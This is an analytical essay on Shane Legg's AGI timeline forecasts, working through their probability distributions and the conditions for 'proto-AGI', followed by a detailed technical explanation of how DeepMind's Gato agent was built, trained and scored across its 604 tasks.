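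The prediction about reinforcement learning in the brain is harder to grade, because Legg didn't say what would count as a good understanding. Neuroscientists made progress, but on a strict reading Legg was wrong. In 2020 researchers from DeepMind and Harvard reported that different dopamine cells in mice predict different amounts of reward, so that together the cells represent a range of possible outcomes and not just the average. But Legg had also expected researchers to find out "in the next year or so" which of three versions of temporal-difference learning the brain uses, and they had not settled this a decade later. In 2022 another group challenged the whole temporal-difference account and proposed that dopamine helps animals work out which earlier events caused a reward.

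Understanding the brain mattered less than Legg expected. Reinforcement learning became central to AI, as he had predicted, but engineers could take its main algorithms from computer science without waiting for a full explanation of the brain. Many of these algorithms were already in a book by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto that Legg recommended to a reader in 2009.

Legg did best on learnt models. He listed several lines of research that might produce them:

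- **Deep belief networks** are stacks of layers, each trained to model the patterns in the layer below.
- **Temporal graphical models** represent how variables affect one another over time.
- **Liquid computation** passes a signal through a fixed, randomly connected network and trains only the part that reads the result.
- **Slow feature analysis** looks for properties that change slowly, such as the identity of an object that is moving across a camera's view.

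None of these led directly to today's systems. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017, and by the end of 2019 transformers trained to predict text could write fluent paragraphs. Transformers do fit Legg's general description, since they have many layers, process sequences and generate data.

Whether they fill the role of the cortex is a matter of judgement. In October 2023 Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that a language model's weights are like the connections between cells in the cortex, because both change slowly as they absorb general patterns. He compared the text in the model's input to working memory. He thought the models still lacked anything like the hippocampus, which lets a person hear a name once and remember it the next day. He expected researchers to fix this by changing the models' design, and saw no big obstacles.

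Legg discussed computing power and algorithms at length in the 2009 post, but not where an AGI would get its training data, which turned out to be essential. In the 2023 interview, as IBTimes UK reports it, he put data near the centre of his case. He said he had taken two ideas from Kurzweil, exponential growth in computing power and in the world's data, and that together they gave people a strong incentive to find algorithms that could use both. He described the "first unlocking step" as training models on more data than a person could experience in a lifetime. This account describes the path AI took better than the post does, but Legg gave it after that path had become clear, so the post is better evidence of how he reasoned in 2009.

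### From two dates to a distribution

On 31 December 2011 Legg wrote that he was leaving his prediction unchanged, and described it as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, provided that "nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war". The mode is the most likely date, and the mean is the average of all possible dates weighted by their probability. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so the waiting time can't be negative and long delays are more likely than under an ordinary bell curve. The possibility of long delays makes Legg's mean later than his mode. He had noticed this effect in 2009, when he first tried to put numbers on his beliefs and found that the probability he gave to the 2030s raised his average from 2025 to 2028.

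A log-normal distribution has two parameters, μ, which sets its centre, and σ, which sets its spread, so the mode and the mean are enough to determine the whole curve once it has a starting point. Legg didn't give a starting point, but the start of 2012, the day after he wrote, is the natural choice. The mode is then 13 years from the start and the mean 16.

1. The mode equals exp(μ − σ²) and the mean equals exp(μ + σ²/2). Dividing the mean by the mode gives 16/13 = exp(1.5σ²).
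2. So σ² = ln(16/13)/1.5 = 0.138, and σ = 0.372.
3. From the mode, μ = ln 13 + 0.138 = 2.703.
4. The median, the date with a 50% chance on either side, is exp(μ) = 14.93 years after the start of 2012, or early December 2026.
5. To find the range that leaves a 10% chance at each end, divide and multiply the median by exp(1.28 × 0.372) = 1.61. The results are 9.3 and 24.1 years, so the 80% range runs from spring 2021 to the start of 2036.

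The exact month of the median matters little. If Legg meant mid-2025 and mid-2028, the median moves to mid-2027, but the 80% range still runs from 2021 to 2036.

He then added, without a probability, that he expected "an impressive proto-AGI within the next 8 years". The AGI curve puts the chance of human-level AGI by the end of 2019 at about 5%. The chance of proto-AGI should be at least that high, since any human-level AGI would presumably also have the basic abilities of a proto-AGI. "I expect" suggests a probability above 50%, but how far above is unclear. If proto-AGI did not arrive by the deadline, a forecaster who had given it 55% would have a Brier score of 0.30, only slightly worse than for answering 50%, while one who had given it 90% would have a much worse score of 0.81.

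### Legg's other numbers

Legg gave a different set of figures in a written interview in 2011. The interviewer asked for the years by which human-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, assuming no global catastrophe halted progress. Legg answered 2018, 2028 and 2050.

These figures contradict the range in the 2009 post. That post gave a 90% chance of arrival between 2018 and 2036, which leaves 10% for all other dates. In the interview, Legg gave 10% to the years before 2018 and another 10% to the years after 2050, so at least 20% falls outside the 2009 range.

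The 2009 range agrees with the log-normal curve, which puts about 90% of its probability between 2018 and 2036. A range that left 5% at each end of the curve would run from 2020 to 2039, but Legg didn't say that his range left equal probability at each end. His claim that the prediction hadn't changed between the two posts therefore holds up well, and the interview is the exception.

A much wider log-normal curve can also come close to the interview's answers. One that passes through the 10% and 90% points has a σ of 0.72, nearly twice the value from the December post. Its median is early 2027, close to Legg's 2028, but its mode is about the start of 2021 and its mean is in 2031.

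| Chance of human-level AGI before the start of | Distribution of 31 December 2011 | Curve fitted to the 2011 interview |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1% | 10% |
| 2020 | 5% | 19% |
| 2028 | 57% | 53% |
| 2037 | 92% | 76% |
| 2050 | 99% | 90% |

The columns roughly agree in the middle but differ widely at the ends. Legg fairly consistently expected human-level AGI in the second half of the 2020s, but he seems to have had no settled view of how likely a much earlier or later date was. He may have been more cautious when someone asked him directly about 10% and 90% than when he chose a mean and a mode and let a formula determine the extremes.

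The difference affects how to judge Legg's forecast if nobody has built a human-level AGI by the start of 2037. The December post implies that this outcome had a chance of about one in twelve, so critics could reasonably call the forecast poor. The interview implies a chance of about one in four, and a forecaster shouldn't lose much credit when something that likely happens. Shulman's objection also looks stronger, because one of Legg's own answers implies that the 90% range was too narrow.

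### The date since 2011

Legg has repeatedly named 2028, though not always with the same meaning. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* notes that in 2012 he still agreed with the 2009 prediction. In the 2023 interview he gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. News coverage treated this as a repeat of his 2011 blog post, but that post gave 2028 as the mean. The 50% figure matches his answer in the 2011 interview.

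By late 2025 Legg distinguished two levels of AGI. He gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI", the level of a typical person, by 2028. Full AGI would also cover exceptional human achievements such as new scientific theories, and The Decoder reports that he expected it three to six years after minimal AGI. Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025) summarises this as full AGI within a decade. Legg had not distinguished the two levels in 2011, so the "human level" in his original forecast could mean either.

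Each year that passes without AGI also removes the early part of a forecast's distribution and makes the median of the rest later, so a forecaster who keeps the same median date has changed the forecast. About a quarter of the probability on Legg's 2011 curve fell before October 2023. If AGI had not arrived by then, the curve implied a 51% chance that it would arrive by the end of 2028, so Legg's even odds were almost exactly what he should have given if he had learnt nothing new in twelve years. The same calculation for December 2025 gives 36%. To say 50% then, Legg must either have become more optimistic or have been describing an easier target than in 2011.

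In his 2009 post, Legg joked that sceptics would deny the arrival of human-level AGI when it came. When some technology executives announced in September 2026 that it had arrived, Legg was among those who disagreed. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the Financial Times the claim was premature. The institute, which Legg directs with Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, publishes essays on AGI. Its launch essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, a stricter standard than the typical human abilities Legg asked for in 2023. The essay acknowledges that current systems still fail at some basic tasks, but predicts that developers will soon close those gaps.

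VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that Legg moved his timeline forward on 25 November 2026, during a month in which AI systems produced a series of major results in mathematics, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Without new evidence, his 2011 distribution would have shifted toward later dates. Its median was in early December 2026, and if human-level AGI had not arrived by then, the new median would be early 2031.

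## The conditions in the forecast and how strictly to read them

Legg described a proto-AGI as a system with "basic vision, basic sound processing, basic movement control ...", all "essentially learnt rather than preprogrammed". It would also "solve a range of simple problems, including novel ones". This gives eight conditions to check: vision, sound, movement, language, learning, being one system, solving a range of simple problems, and solving novel ones. Each has a strict reading, which is the most demanding reasonable interpretation, and a lenient reading, which is the least demanding one.

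Legg left out two requirements that readers might assume. He applied "essentially learnt" only to the four abilities, so a proto-AGI could use some hand-written procedures to solve problems. He also didn't require the abilities to work together, as they must when a robot fetches a cup that someone has asked for aloud.

Nobody can score the word "impressive", because Legg didn't say whom the system had to impress. A program that would have astonished researchers in 2011 may bore people now. Further tests of a system's abilities couldn't settle whether it is impressive, so it is better to leave the word out, although this makes the forecast slightly easier to fulfil.

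### Seeing and hearing

MC-AIXI, the game-learning program that Legg presented in his 2009 talk, shows what his forecast required that existing systems could not do. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) explain in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* that it played Pac-Man without seeing the screen. Instead, it received 16 bits at each step: four for nearby walls, four for visible ghosts, four for visible food, three for the smell of food and one for the effect of a power pill. They thought it unrealistic to expect the program to handle real images or sound.

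On a lenient reading, a system has basic vision if it can take in pixels and use them, for example to play a video game. A strict reading requires it to recognise everyday objects and describe unfamiliar photographs. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes tests for an AI with the mental abilities of a well-educated adult. Some of the easier ones, such as captioning an image or counting the people in it, would be suitable tests of basic vision.

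"Basic sound processing" could mean recognising speech or making use of any kind of audio. Legg listed language separately, which favours the broader meaning, since a dog can process sound without understanding sentences. A lenient test could therefore ask a system to tell apart ten sounds, such as a doorbell and a bark. A strict test would use ordinary speech from unfamiliar speakers. The choice matters because a system can have one audio skill and lack another. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the language model GPT-5 full marks for transcribing speech but none for rhythm or musical judgement.

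*A Study on Artificial Intelligence IQ and Standard Intelligent Model* (2015) includes a strict test of hearing, in which the examiner asks aloud, "What is nine plus twelve?" A system gets no marks if it cannot take spoken input, if its first answer is wrong, or if it takes more than three minutes. A system that scores zero could have failed to hear the question, understand it or add the numbers, so a transcription test would be needed to isolate hearing.

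### Moving and using language

Legg didn't say movement had to be physical. The 2012 AGI roadmap by Adams and colleagues allowed either a robot or a virtual body in its preschool scenario, though they thought a robot would add significant value. One of their robot tasks would make a good strict test. A teacher moves the robot's body into a position, and the robot has to return to a normal stance and then repeat the position by itself.

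A lenient reading accepts a simulated body, as long as the system controls its joints or motors. Choosing "left" in Pac-Man shouldn't count, because the game's own code produces the movement. If it did count, almost any game-playing program would pass. Later tests of general AI may not help judge this condition. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and motors, so a system could score 100% on their test and still not be a proto-AGI by Legg's description.

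On the lenient reading, a system meets the language condition if it can follow simple commands or produce relevant phrases on a limited range of subjects. PetBrain's virtual dog met this standard, though not mainly through learning. On the strict reading, a system must hold an unscripted conversation and correctly answer questions about a short story it hasn't met before. The roadmap's reading scenario begins with picture books, a suitable level for "basic" language, but later requires the system to judge an author's purpose and fairness, which is well beyond basic.

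### What counts as learnt

Every learning system contains some hand-written parts, including the learning algorithm itself, and the word "essentially" allows them. Meeting the condition depends on whether the hand-written parts supply the ability or only help the system learn and use it.

Hand-written rewards are usually permissible. In MC-AIXI's Pac-Man task, the program earned 10 points for each piece of food and 100 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 50 for being caught. These rewards defined success, but the program had to discover how to achieve it. It learnt to seek food and run from ghosts, though not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Legg expected reinforcement learning to be central to AGI, so he can hardly have meant to exclude such rewards. But a designer who gives a robot points for each small stage of a grasp has specified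 too much of the movement. A strict reading would allow rewards only for the result.

A hand-written tool breaches the condition if it provides one of the four abilities. A speech recogniser made of hand-written rules does, but a calculator doesn't, because arithmetic is not on Legg's list. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds that hide a weakness, such as a search engine that makes up for a model's unreliable memory. The simplest test is to disconnect the hand-written tools and check which abilities remain. A lenient scorer could leave minor aids connected, such as code that holds a robot's joint at the angle set by the learnt policy.

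### Four meanings of "one system"

Legg wrote "a system" and never explained how unified it had to be, whereas the Metaculus question on weakly general AI has a rule about this. People can mean at least four different things by "one system".

The loosest technical meaning is that every part has the same architecture, or design. MC-AIXI was one system in this sense, since it learnt every game with the same algorithm. But it built a separate model for each game, and its programmers adjusted settings such as how far ahead it planned, from two steps in a simple poker game to twelve in a small grid. Four transformers trained separately to see, hear, move and talk would also count as one system. This meaning fits Legg's words badly, because a design has no abilities until someone trains it.

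A much stricter meaning is that one set of weights does everything. This excludes a network that engineers must fine-tune into a different version for each ability. It allows mixture-of-experts networks, which send each token through only a few of their many internal parts, because those parts all belong to one trained network. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) describes this routing as choosing "among specialists within one representational space". It adds that nobody has shown that the specialists influence one another in both directions, so shared weights don't guarantee close integration.

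"One system" can also mean one model that calls others. A language model might send a recording to a speech recogniser, read the transcript and then instruct a separate robot controller. The boundary is hard to draw, because the speech recogniser could be described as either a tool or a collaborating model. *CTM-AI* (2026) counts a single model that manages its own tools as unified, but not a team of agents that divide up audio, video and text.

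Finally, "one system" can mean one product, which is anything users reach through a single app or device. This includes even a "big switch statement" of separate narrow programs. Adams and colleagues point out that the programs behind the switch might be able to learn a great deal, so such a product need not be trivial. But under this reading, a phone with enough unrelated apps would count as a proto-AGI.

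The most reasonable strict reading is the same weights, and the most reasonable lenient one is a model that calls others.

### What "simple problems" meant around 2011

The problems MC-AIXI could learn are a low estimate of what Legg meant by "simple". In one, a tiger is behind one door and gold is behind another. The program loses 1 point each time it listens, and listening reveals the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. Opening a door either wins 10 points or loses 100, so the program has to learn how much to listen before opening one. MC-AIXI came close to the best possible play in eight of its nine test problems, though it needed about 500,000 steps of experience at noughts and crosses against an opponent who moved at random. According to Wood, it was learning draughts at the time of Legg's talk, and chess was next.

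Three months before his forecast, Legg also published a test that defines simplicity exactly. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011), a computer generated thousands of small random programs, each of which served as a problem for an agent. The program determined what the agent observed and how much reward it received after each action, and the agent had to work out the rules by trial and error. Its score was its average reward across the problems, with random behaviour scoring zero. Each additional binary digit in a program halved the chance of drawing it, so the simplest problems, those with the shortest programs, counted most.

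The length of a problem's description doesn't determine how hard people find it, however. Many programs of only 30 symbols produced problems that Legg and Veness found incomprehensible. Picking up a cup is easy for most people, but a full description of the task would be very long. Legg and Veness's test is therefore better evidence that Legg wanted breadth than of how difficult he thought each problem should be.

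The roadmap's scenarios are closer to everyday problems:

| Scenario | What the system has to do | Legg's abilities it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Video games | Learn many games from their pictures and sound, including games unknown to its developers | Vision, sound |
| Preschool | Build with blocks, play with balls, talk and act out roles | All four |
| Reading | Work through the school reading curriculum and take the children's tests | Vision, language |
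| Stories and scenes | Retell a story as a film, or describe a film in words | Vision, language, often sound |
| School | Join a high-school class as an on-screen character, with software or hidden staff handling perception | Language |
| Coffee | Enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee to the householder's taste | All four |

Adams and colleagues thought that even Pong might be too hard a starting point for the video-game scenario. They regarded making coffee as the equivalent of a Turing test for robots, although most ten-year-olds can do it with a little experience. If "simple" meant simple for a person, a proto-AGI would need nearly human-level skill, so games with few rules, block-building and questions about picture books are more plausible standards.

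Earlier in 2011, an interviewer asked Legg for a milestone after which he would expect human-level AI within five years. He suggested a machine that could learn "a really wide range of games" from perception and transfer its understanding between them. His forecast put proto-AGI about five years before the most likely date for human-level AGI, so he may have had machines at a similar stage in mind. This supports a broad reading of "range". But the forecast doesn't mention transfer, so it would be unfair to add that condition afterwards.

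*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's five-level scale of generality, which helps to distinguish a lenient reading of "range" from a strict one. An agent at the second level masters closely related tasks, such as board games. This is enough for the lenient reading, but the strict one requires problems from several unrelated families.

### What makes a problem novel

MC-AIXI started each game with no information about it, so every game was novel at first. On this lenient reading, a system passes if it can learn a new task through further training, without new programming. Adams and colleagues adopted a similar rule for AGI, which lets a system change greatly over time as long as it makes the changes itself. The strict reading, which is closer to ordinary usage, requires a system to solve an unfamiliar kind of problem using only the instructions and experience in its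 input, with no change to its weights.

The tester also has to know that the problem is new to the system. Outsiders should write the tasks after training has finished, because developers may have included similar ones in the training data. A maze with a different layout is a weak test for a system that has practised on thousands of mazes. If the system needs fine-tuning, the tester should repeat the other tests afterwards, since training on a new task can damage old skills.

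The full set of readings is then:

| Condition | Lenient reading | Strict reading | Observable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | Uses pixels for a narrow task | Describes everyday scenes | Play a game from its screen; caption new photographs |
| Sound | Tells common sounds apart | Recognises ordinary speech | Sort ten sounds; transcribe unfamiliar speakers |
| Movement | Controls a simulated body | Controls a real robot | Reach a target; copy a position |
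| Language | Handles simple commands or phrases | Converses and understands stories | Follow new commands; answer questions about a new story |
| Learning | Training supplies the abilities, with minor hand-written aids | No hand-written aids, and rewards only for results | Disconnect the aids and inspect the rewards |
| One system | One model calls others | One set of weights | Trace which weights produce each result |
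| Range of simple problems | Several related problems | Problems from unrelated families | Give it games, puzzles and practical tasks |
| Novel problems | Learns them with more training | Solves them with fixed weights | Use tasks that outsiders wrote after training |

Legg set no pass marks, so any exact figure would be the scorer's choice. A sensible minimum is for an agent to do clearly better than chance on the lenient tests and to succeed most of the time on the strict ones.

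### Why the weakest ability decides the verdict

Legg joined his conditions with "and", so a system has to meet all of them, and excellent language can't make up for failing at sound. An average score could hide that failure. A system that scores 90 for vision, movement and language but only 10 for sound still averages 70.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) compares ways of combining scores using the generalised mean. For scores s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>n</sub>, this is the average of s<sub>i</sub><sup>p</sup>, raised to the power 1/p. With p = 1 it is the ordinary average, and lower values of p give low scores more influence. In the example, the result approaches 52 as p approaches 0, and it is 30 at p = −1. As p falls without limit, the result approaches 10, the lowest score. A list that requires every item works like this last case, because the weakest item determines the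 result.

The choice of method can change the verdict on a real system. When Fourati applied these methods to the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, the ordinary average was 58%, but a measure covering the range from p = −1 to p = 1 gave only 24%. The minimum was zero, because GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage. The minimum alone is a poor guide to progress, since it stays the same however much the other abilities improve. Recording every condition separately is more informative.

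A forecast with many conditions is also less likely to come true than it looks. If each of the eight conditions had an independent 90% chance of being true by the deadline, the chance of all eight would be only 43%. The conditions are related, because progress in machine learning helps with several at once, and this raises the figure. But the chance of all eight can never be higher than the chance of the least likely one.

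### Two invented systems

Alder is a single network with one set of weights. It has learned through training to describe photographs, hold conversations, move a real robot arm and solve many kinds of simple problem, including unfamiliar ones. It cannot receive sound, so it meets seven of the eight conditions on the strict readings and fails the forecast on every reading. Its developers then let it call a separately trained speech recogniser, a change that might take them a day.

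Birch consists of four separately trained models: an image captioner, a speech recogniser, a controller for a simulated arm and a language model that solves several kinds of simple problem. The language model needs extra training to solve new kinds. In the first version, a hand-written selector sends each input to one of the four models. In a later version, the language model has learnt to call the other three and use their results.

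Here are the verdicts if every condition apart from "one system" has its lenient reading:

| Meaning of "one system" | Alder | Alder with speech recogniser | Birch with selector | Birch run by its language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| One model that calls others | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Same architecture | Fails | Passes if both networks are transformers | Passes if all four are transformers | Passes if all four are transformers |
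| One product | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The later version of Birch is a proto-AGI on the lenient readings, but it meets only five conditions on the strict ones. The original Alder is not a proto-AGI even on the lenient readings. If the scorer requires a real robot, Birch fails in every row, and the verdicts on Alder don't change.

### The scoring table

A scorer has to apply the table to one dated version of a system. If a 2024 version could see and a 2026 version could hear but not see, neither would have both abilities. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that gradually receives new weights, instructions and conversations, and raises the question of when it becomes a different agent.

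Each empty cell under a reading takes "yes", "no" or "not shown". "Not shown" is for abilities that nobody has publicly tested, since the system may still have them. The forecast comes true on a set of readings only if every condition gets a "yes".

| Condition | Lenient reading met? | Strict reading met? | Evidence and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | | | |
| Sound | | | |
| Movement | | | |
| Language | | | |
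| Learning | | | |
| One system | | | |
| Range of simple problems | | | |
| Novel problems | | | |
| **All eight** | | | |

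## How Gato works and how its 604 tasks were scored

DeepMind published Gato in May 2022. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes it as one transformer with one set of weights, trained on 604 tasks. DreamerV3, another broad system, shares only its learning algorithm and settings across more than 150 tasks. It trains a separate model and policy for each task, according to *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026).

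DeepMind trained Gato much like a language model, to predict the next token, but only where that token was text or an action. Most of the recordings it learnt to copy came from other AI programs.

### From screens and joints to tokens

| Data | How Gato represents it | Code numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Words and fragments of words from a fixed list of 32,000 | 0 to 31,999 |
| Images | Patches of 16 × 16 pixels, in reading order | None; a small network processes the pixels |
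| Button presses and other whole numbers | The number itself | 0 to 1,023 |
| Joint torques, angles and other continuous values | One of 1,024 equal bins between −1 and 1 | 32,000 to 33,023 |

In Gato's training data, a torque (a turning force) is a number between −1 and 1. A torque of 0.5 falls into bin 768, so its code is 32,768. Each bin is about 0.002 wide, so the rounding loses little precision. Buttons and text share some codes, so the number 3 can represent a joystick position or a piece of text, and the network has to infer which from the context.

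Sensor readings such as joint speeds can be far larger than 1, so the software first compresses them with the formula F(x) = sgn(x) ln(100|x| + 1) / ln(25,601). A reading of 1 becomes 0.45, a reading of 10 becomes 0.68, and a reading of 100 becomes 0.91. Readings between 0 and 1 therefore take up nearly half of the positive bins, which preserves detail in small movements.

The network then converts each token into a list of 2,048 numbers. For text, buttons and continuous values, it looks up the list in a table it learnt during training. For an image patch, it computes the list from the pixels and adds information about the patch's position in the image. For each moment of a task, the sequence contains the observations, then a separator token, then the action.

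### One step of an Atari game

Suppose that Gato is playing Pong and that the screen image measures 80 by 64 pixels. One step works like this:

1. Before play starts, the researchers give Gato a prompt, the first 1,024 tokens of a recording in which another agent plays Pong successfully. Gato gets no label that identifies the task, so the recording shows it what to do.
2. The software cuts the current screen into 5 × 4 = 20 patches and adds them to the sequence, followed by a separator.
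3. The transformer calculates a probability for each possible next token. It might give 70% to the code for "up", 20% to "stay" and 10% to "down".
4. The software picks one code at random in those proportions, say "up", and converts it into a button press.
5. The game moves forward and produces a new screen. The code for "up" stays in the sequence, and the process repeats from step 2.

Each step of Pong uses 22 tokens. Gato can attend to 1,024 tokens at once, or about 46 steps, which are the most recent ones once the prompt has dropped out of range. The researchers also let it reuse some earlier calculations, which extends its memory a little.

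The real robot arm is more demanding because it has two cameras, which each produce 64 patches, and needs a new command every twentieth of a second. To keep up, the researchers cut Gato's context for this task to a single step and had it output all the parts of a command at once instead of one token at a time. Gato still took about a hundredth of a second too long for each command. The researchers limited it to 1.18 billion weights, when language models of the time had hundreds of billions, because it had to control the arm at this speed.

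### Training on text and actions only

The loss is the measure of error that training reduces. For a batch B of sequences, Gato's loss is:

L(θ, B) = −Σ<sub>b</sub> Σ<sub>l</sub> m(b, l) log p<sub>θ</sub>(s<sub>l</sub><sup>(b)</sup> | s<sub>1</sub><sup>(b)</sup>, …, s<sub>l−1</sub><sup>(b)</sup>)

Here θ stands for the weights, and s<sub>l</sub><sup>(b)</sup> is the token at position l in sequence b. p<sub>θ</sub> is the probability the network gives this token after processing all the earlier ones. The mask, m(b, l), is 1 if the token is text or a recorded action and 0 otherwise.

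In the Pong example, suppose the recorded agent pressed "up" and Gato gave "up" a probability of 0.7. This step adds −ln 0.7 = 0.36 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.95, the step adds only 0.05. Gato is trained to predict only the action, so the step's other 21 tokens (20 image patches and a separator) add nothing to the loss.

The mask also means that Gato isn't trained to predict the next screen. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes a policy from a forward dynamics model, which predicts the consequences of an action. Some newer systems learn both, but Gato is trained only as a policy. Its weights may still capture something about how a game behaves, because that helps predict a good player's actions. Reed and colleagues mention predicting observations as a possible extension.

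A quarter of the training sequences began with part of another recording of the same task, so that Gato would learn to use prompts. Half of these excerpts came from the end of a recording, which often shows the goal. Prompts also help Gato distinguish between tasks that look alike. If it starts with an action that suits the wrong task, that action becomes part of its history and makes the wrong task look more likely at the next step. All of Gato's published control tests began with a successful demonstration by default, so the results measure how well it performs after being shown the task.

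### Where the recordings came from

Most of the control data came from specialist agents trained with reinforcement learning. For each Atari game, the researchers trained an agent for 200 million steps and recorded a random sample of about 20,000 of its attempts during training. Many of these attempts were poor because the agent was still learning. Gato therefore trained only on attempts that scored at least 80% of the "expert return", which is the best average score the specialist sustained over a long run of attempts.

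Training a model to imitate other models is a form of distillation. This method lets Gato combine the skills of many specialist models in one network, but gives it little chance of outperforming them.

Some of the recordings came from other sources. Those for BabyAI, where an agent follows written instructions in a grid world, came from a built-in bot that uses hidden information to find the best solution. Those for DM Lab, a set of first-person 3D worlds, came from one agent that had trained on 18 levels. The researchers ran it on those levels and 237 more.

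Text and images made up the other 14.7% of the training mixture. The text came from web pages, books, news articles and computer code. The image datasets paired pictures with captions, surrounding text, or questions and answers.

Gato processed about 524 billion tokens in a million training steps, but each dataset's share of those tokens was not proportional to its size. The 51 standard Atari games supplied 9.5% of the tokens, so Gato went through their recordings about 40 times. DM Lab supplied a similar share, but its dataset was so much larger that Gato covered only about a quarter of it.

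### The expert-normalised score

Points in Pong and points in another game are not comparable, so Reed and colleagues rescaled the results. An expert-normalised score sets random play at 0% and the specialist at 100%:

score = 100 × (agent − random) / (expert − random)

Suppose random play earns 200 points, the expert earns 1,000 and the agent earns 700. The agent's score is (700 − 200) / (1,000 − 200) = 62.5%. Dividing 700 by 1,000 would give 70%, but this would credit the agent with 200 points it could have earned by pressing buttons at random. In Pong, where random play loses by about 21 points and an excellent player wins by 21, a score of 50% means the agent wins as many points as its opponent on average.

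The score depends heavily on who counts as the expert. If an average person scores 600 points in the same invented game, the agent's human-normalised score is 500/400, or 125%. Gato averages only 30.9% on the standard Atari games but matches or beats the average person on 23 of them, because the specialists were far better than people at many of the games.

The two scales are easy to confuse. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (Szot, Mazoure and colleagues, 2024) compares its generalist agent, GEA, with Gato on Atari and reports a higher score for GEA, 32.7 to 31. But according to the appendix, GEA's score treats average human play as 100% and covers 44 games, while Gato's treats the specialists' performance as 100% and covers 51, so the comparison doesn't show which agent plays better.

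### How Gato did on its training tasks

Reed and colleagues ran Gato 50 times on each simulated task. Their averages cover 12 of the 16 control datasets:

| Domain | What the agent does | Tasks | Share of training | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | Follows instructions in a grid world | 46 | 9.1% | 93.2% |
| DM Lab | Explores 3D worlds | 254 | 9.4% | 91.4% |
| Meta-World | Uses a simulated robot arm, for example to open a drawer | 45 | 9.0% | 87.0% |
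| Manipulation Playground | Moves objects with another simulated arm | 4 | 1.7% | 83.8% |
| Sokoban | Pushes boxes to target squares | 1 | 1.3% | 68.0% |
| Control Suite | Controls simulated bodies, using exact measurements | 30 | 4.6% | 63.6% |
| Modular RL | Moves bodies that have different sets of limbs | 38 | 8.2% | 62.9% |
| Procgen | Plays games with computer-generated levels | 16 | 5.3% | 60.8% |
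| Stacking simulator | Stacks one block on another | 1 | 1.3% | 58.0% |
| Atari Extended | Plays further Atari games at varying difficulty | 28 | 10.0% | 57.8% |
| Atari | Plays 51 standard games | 51 | 9.5% | 30.9% |
| Control Suite from pixels | Controls simulated bodies, using images | 28 | 7.1% | 26.3% |

In Meta-World, Gato scored above 50% on 44 of the 45 tasks and above 80% on 35. In BabyAI, it scored above 80% on all but three levels, and 75% on BossLevel, the hardest. Two earlier systems scored 77% and 90% on BossLevel, but each had trained only on that level and had a million demonstrations, compared with 100,000 recordings for Gato.

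The Control Suite results suggest that Gato was much worse at controlling a body from images than from exact measurements. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since different specialists set the 100% mark in the two versions, but 26.3% from images against 63.6% from measurements is a large difference for nearly the same tasks. Gato also received exact information about the simulated objects in Meta-World, where it scored highly.

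Gato controlled a real robot that had 20 seconds to put a red block on a blue one while ignoring a green one. The blocks came in five sets of shapes. On four of the five sets, an earlier version of Gato closely matched or beat an agent trained only for stacking when the training data included these shapes. On one set, Gato succeeded in 57.6% of attempts and the other agent in 60.8%. On another, Gato succeeded in 89% and the other agent in 87.8%. The final version was also competitive on shapes missing from its training data.

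Reed and colleagues published samples but no scores for conversation and captioning. They printed the first three captions Gato produced for each picture, which gives a fair impression of its ability. They hand-picked the conversations, and they acknowledge that Gato's replies were often superficial or wrong.

### What the headline number counts

The best-known summary of these results is that Gato scored above 50% of expert level on more than 450 of 604 tasks. The 604 tasks consist of 596 control tasks and eight text and image datasets. The datasets have no expert score, so they could not have been among the 450. Leaving them out raises the share of tasks above the 50% threshold only slightly, from 75% to 76%.

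The mix of control tasks matters more, because 254 of them (43%) are DM Lab levels. These levels test different skills, such as climbing stairs or using a tool, but share the same viewpoint and controls. If Gato passed all 254, it passed about 57% of the other control tasks. The DM Lab standard may also have been lenient, since the agent that set it had trained on only 18 levels, not the 237 added later.

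An invented example shows how the method of summarising results can change which agent looks better. Cedar and Elm each attempt eight mazes, one Atari game and one robot task:

| | Cedar | Elm |
|---|---|---|
| Score on each of eight mazes | 95% | 60% |
| Score on the Atari game | 20% | 60% |
| Score on the robot task | 20% | 60% |
| Tasks above 50% | 8 | 10 |
| Tasks above 75% | 8 | 0 |
| Average over the ten tasks | 80% | 60% |
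| Average over the three domains | 45% | 60% |

Elm wins if we count the tasks on which each agent scores above 50%, but Cedar wins if the threshold is 75%. Counting also ignores how far each score is from the threshold. Cedar has the higher average over tasks because eight of the ten tasks are mazes, but Elm has the higher average over domains, where all the mazes together count only as much as the robot task.

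These methods give different figures when applied to Gato's published results. The average over the 542 tasks in the 12 domains is 75.8%, and it falls to 62.0% without DM Lab. The average over domains is 65.3%. Averaging over domains also distorts the result, because the single Sokoban task gets as much weight as all 254 levels of DM Lab. The result also depends on how the domains are divided. If the two Atari sets count as one domain and the two versions of the Control Suite as another, the average rises to 69.4%.

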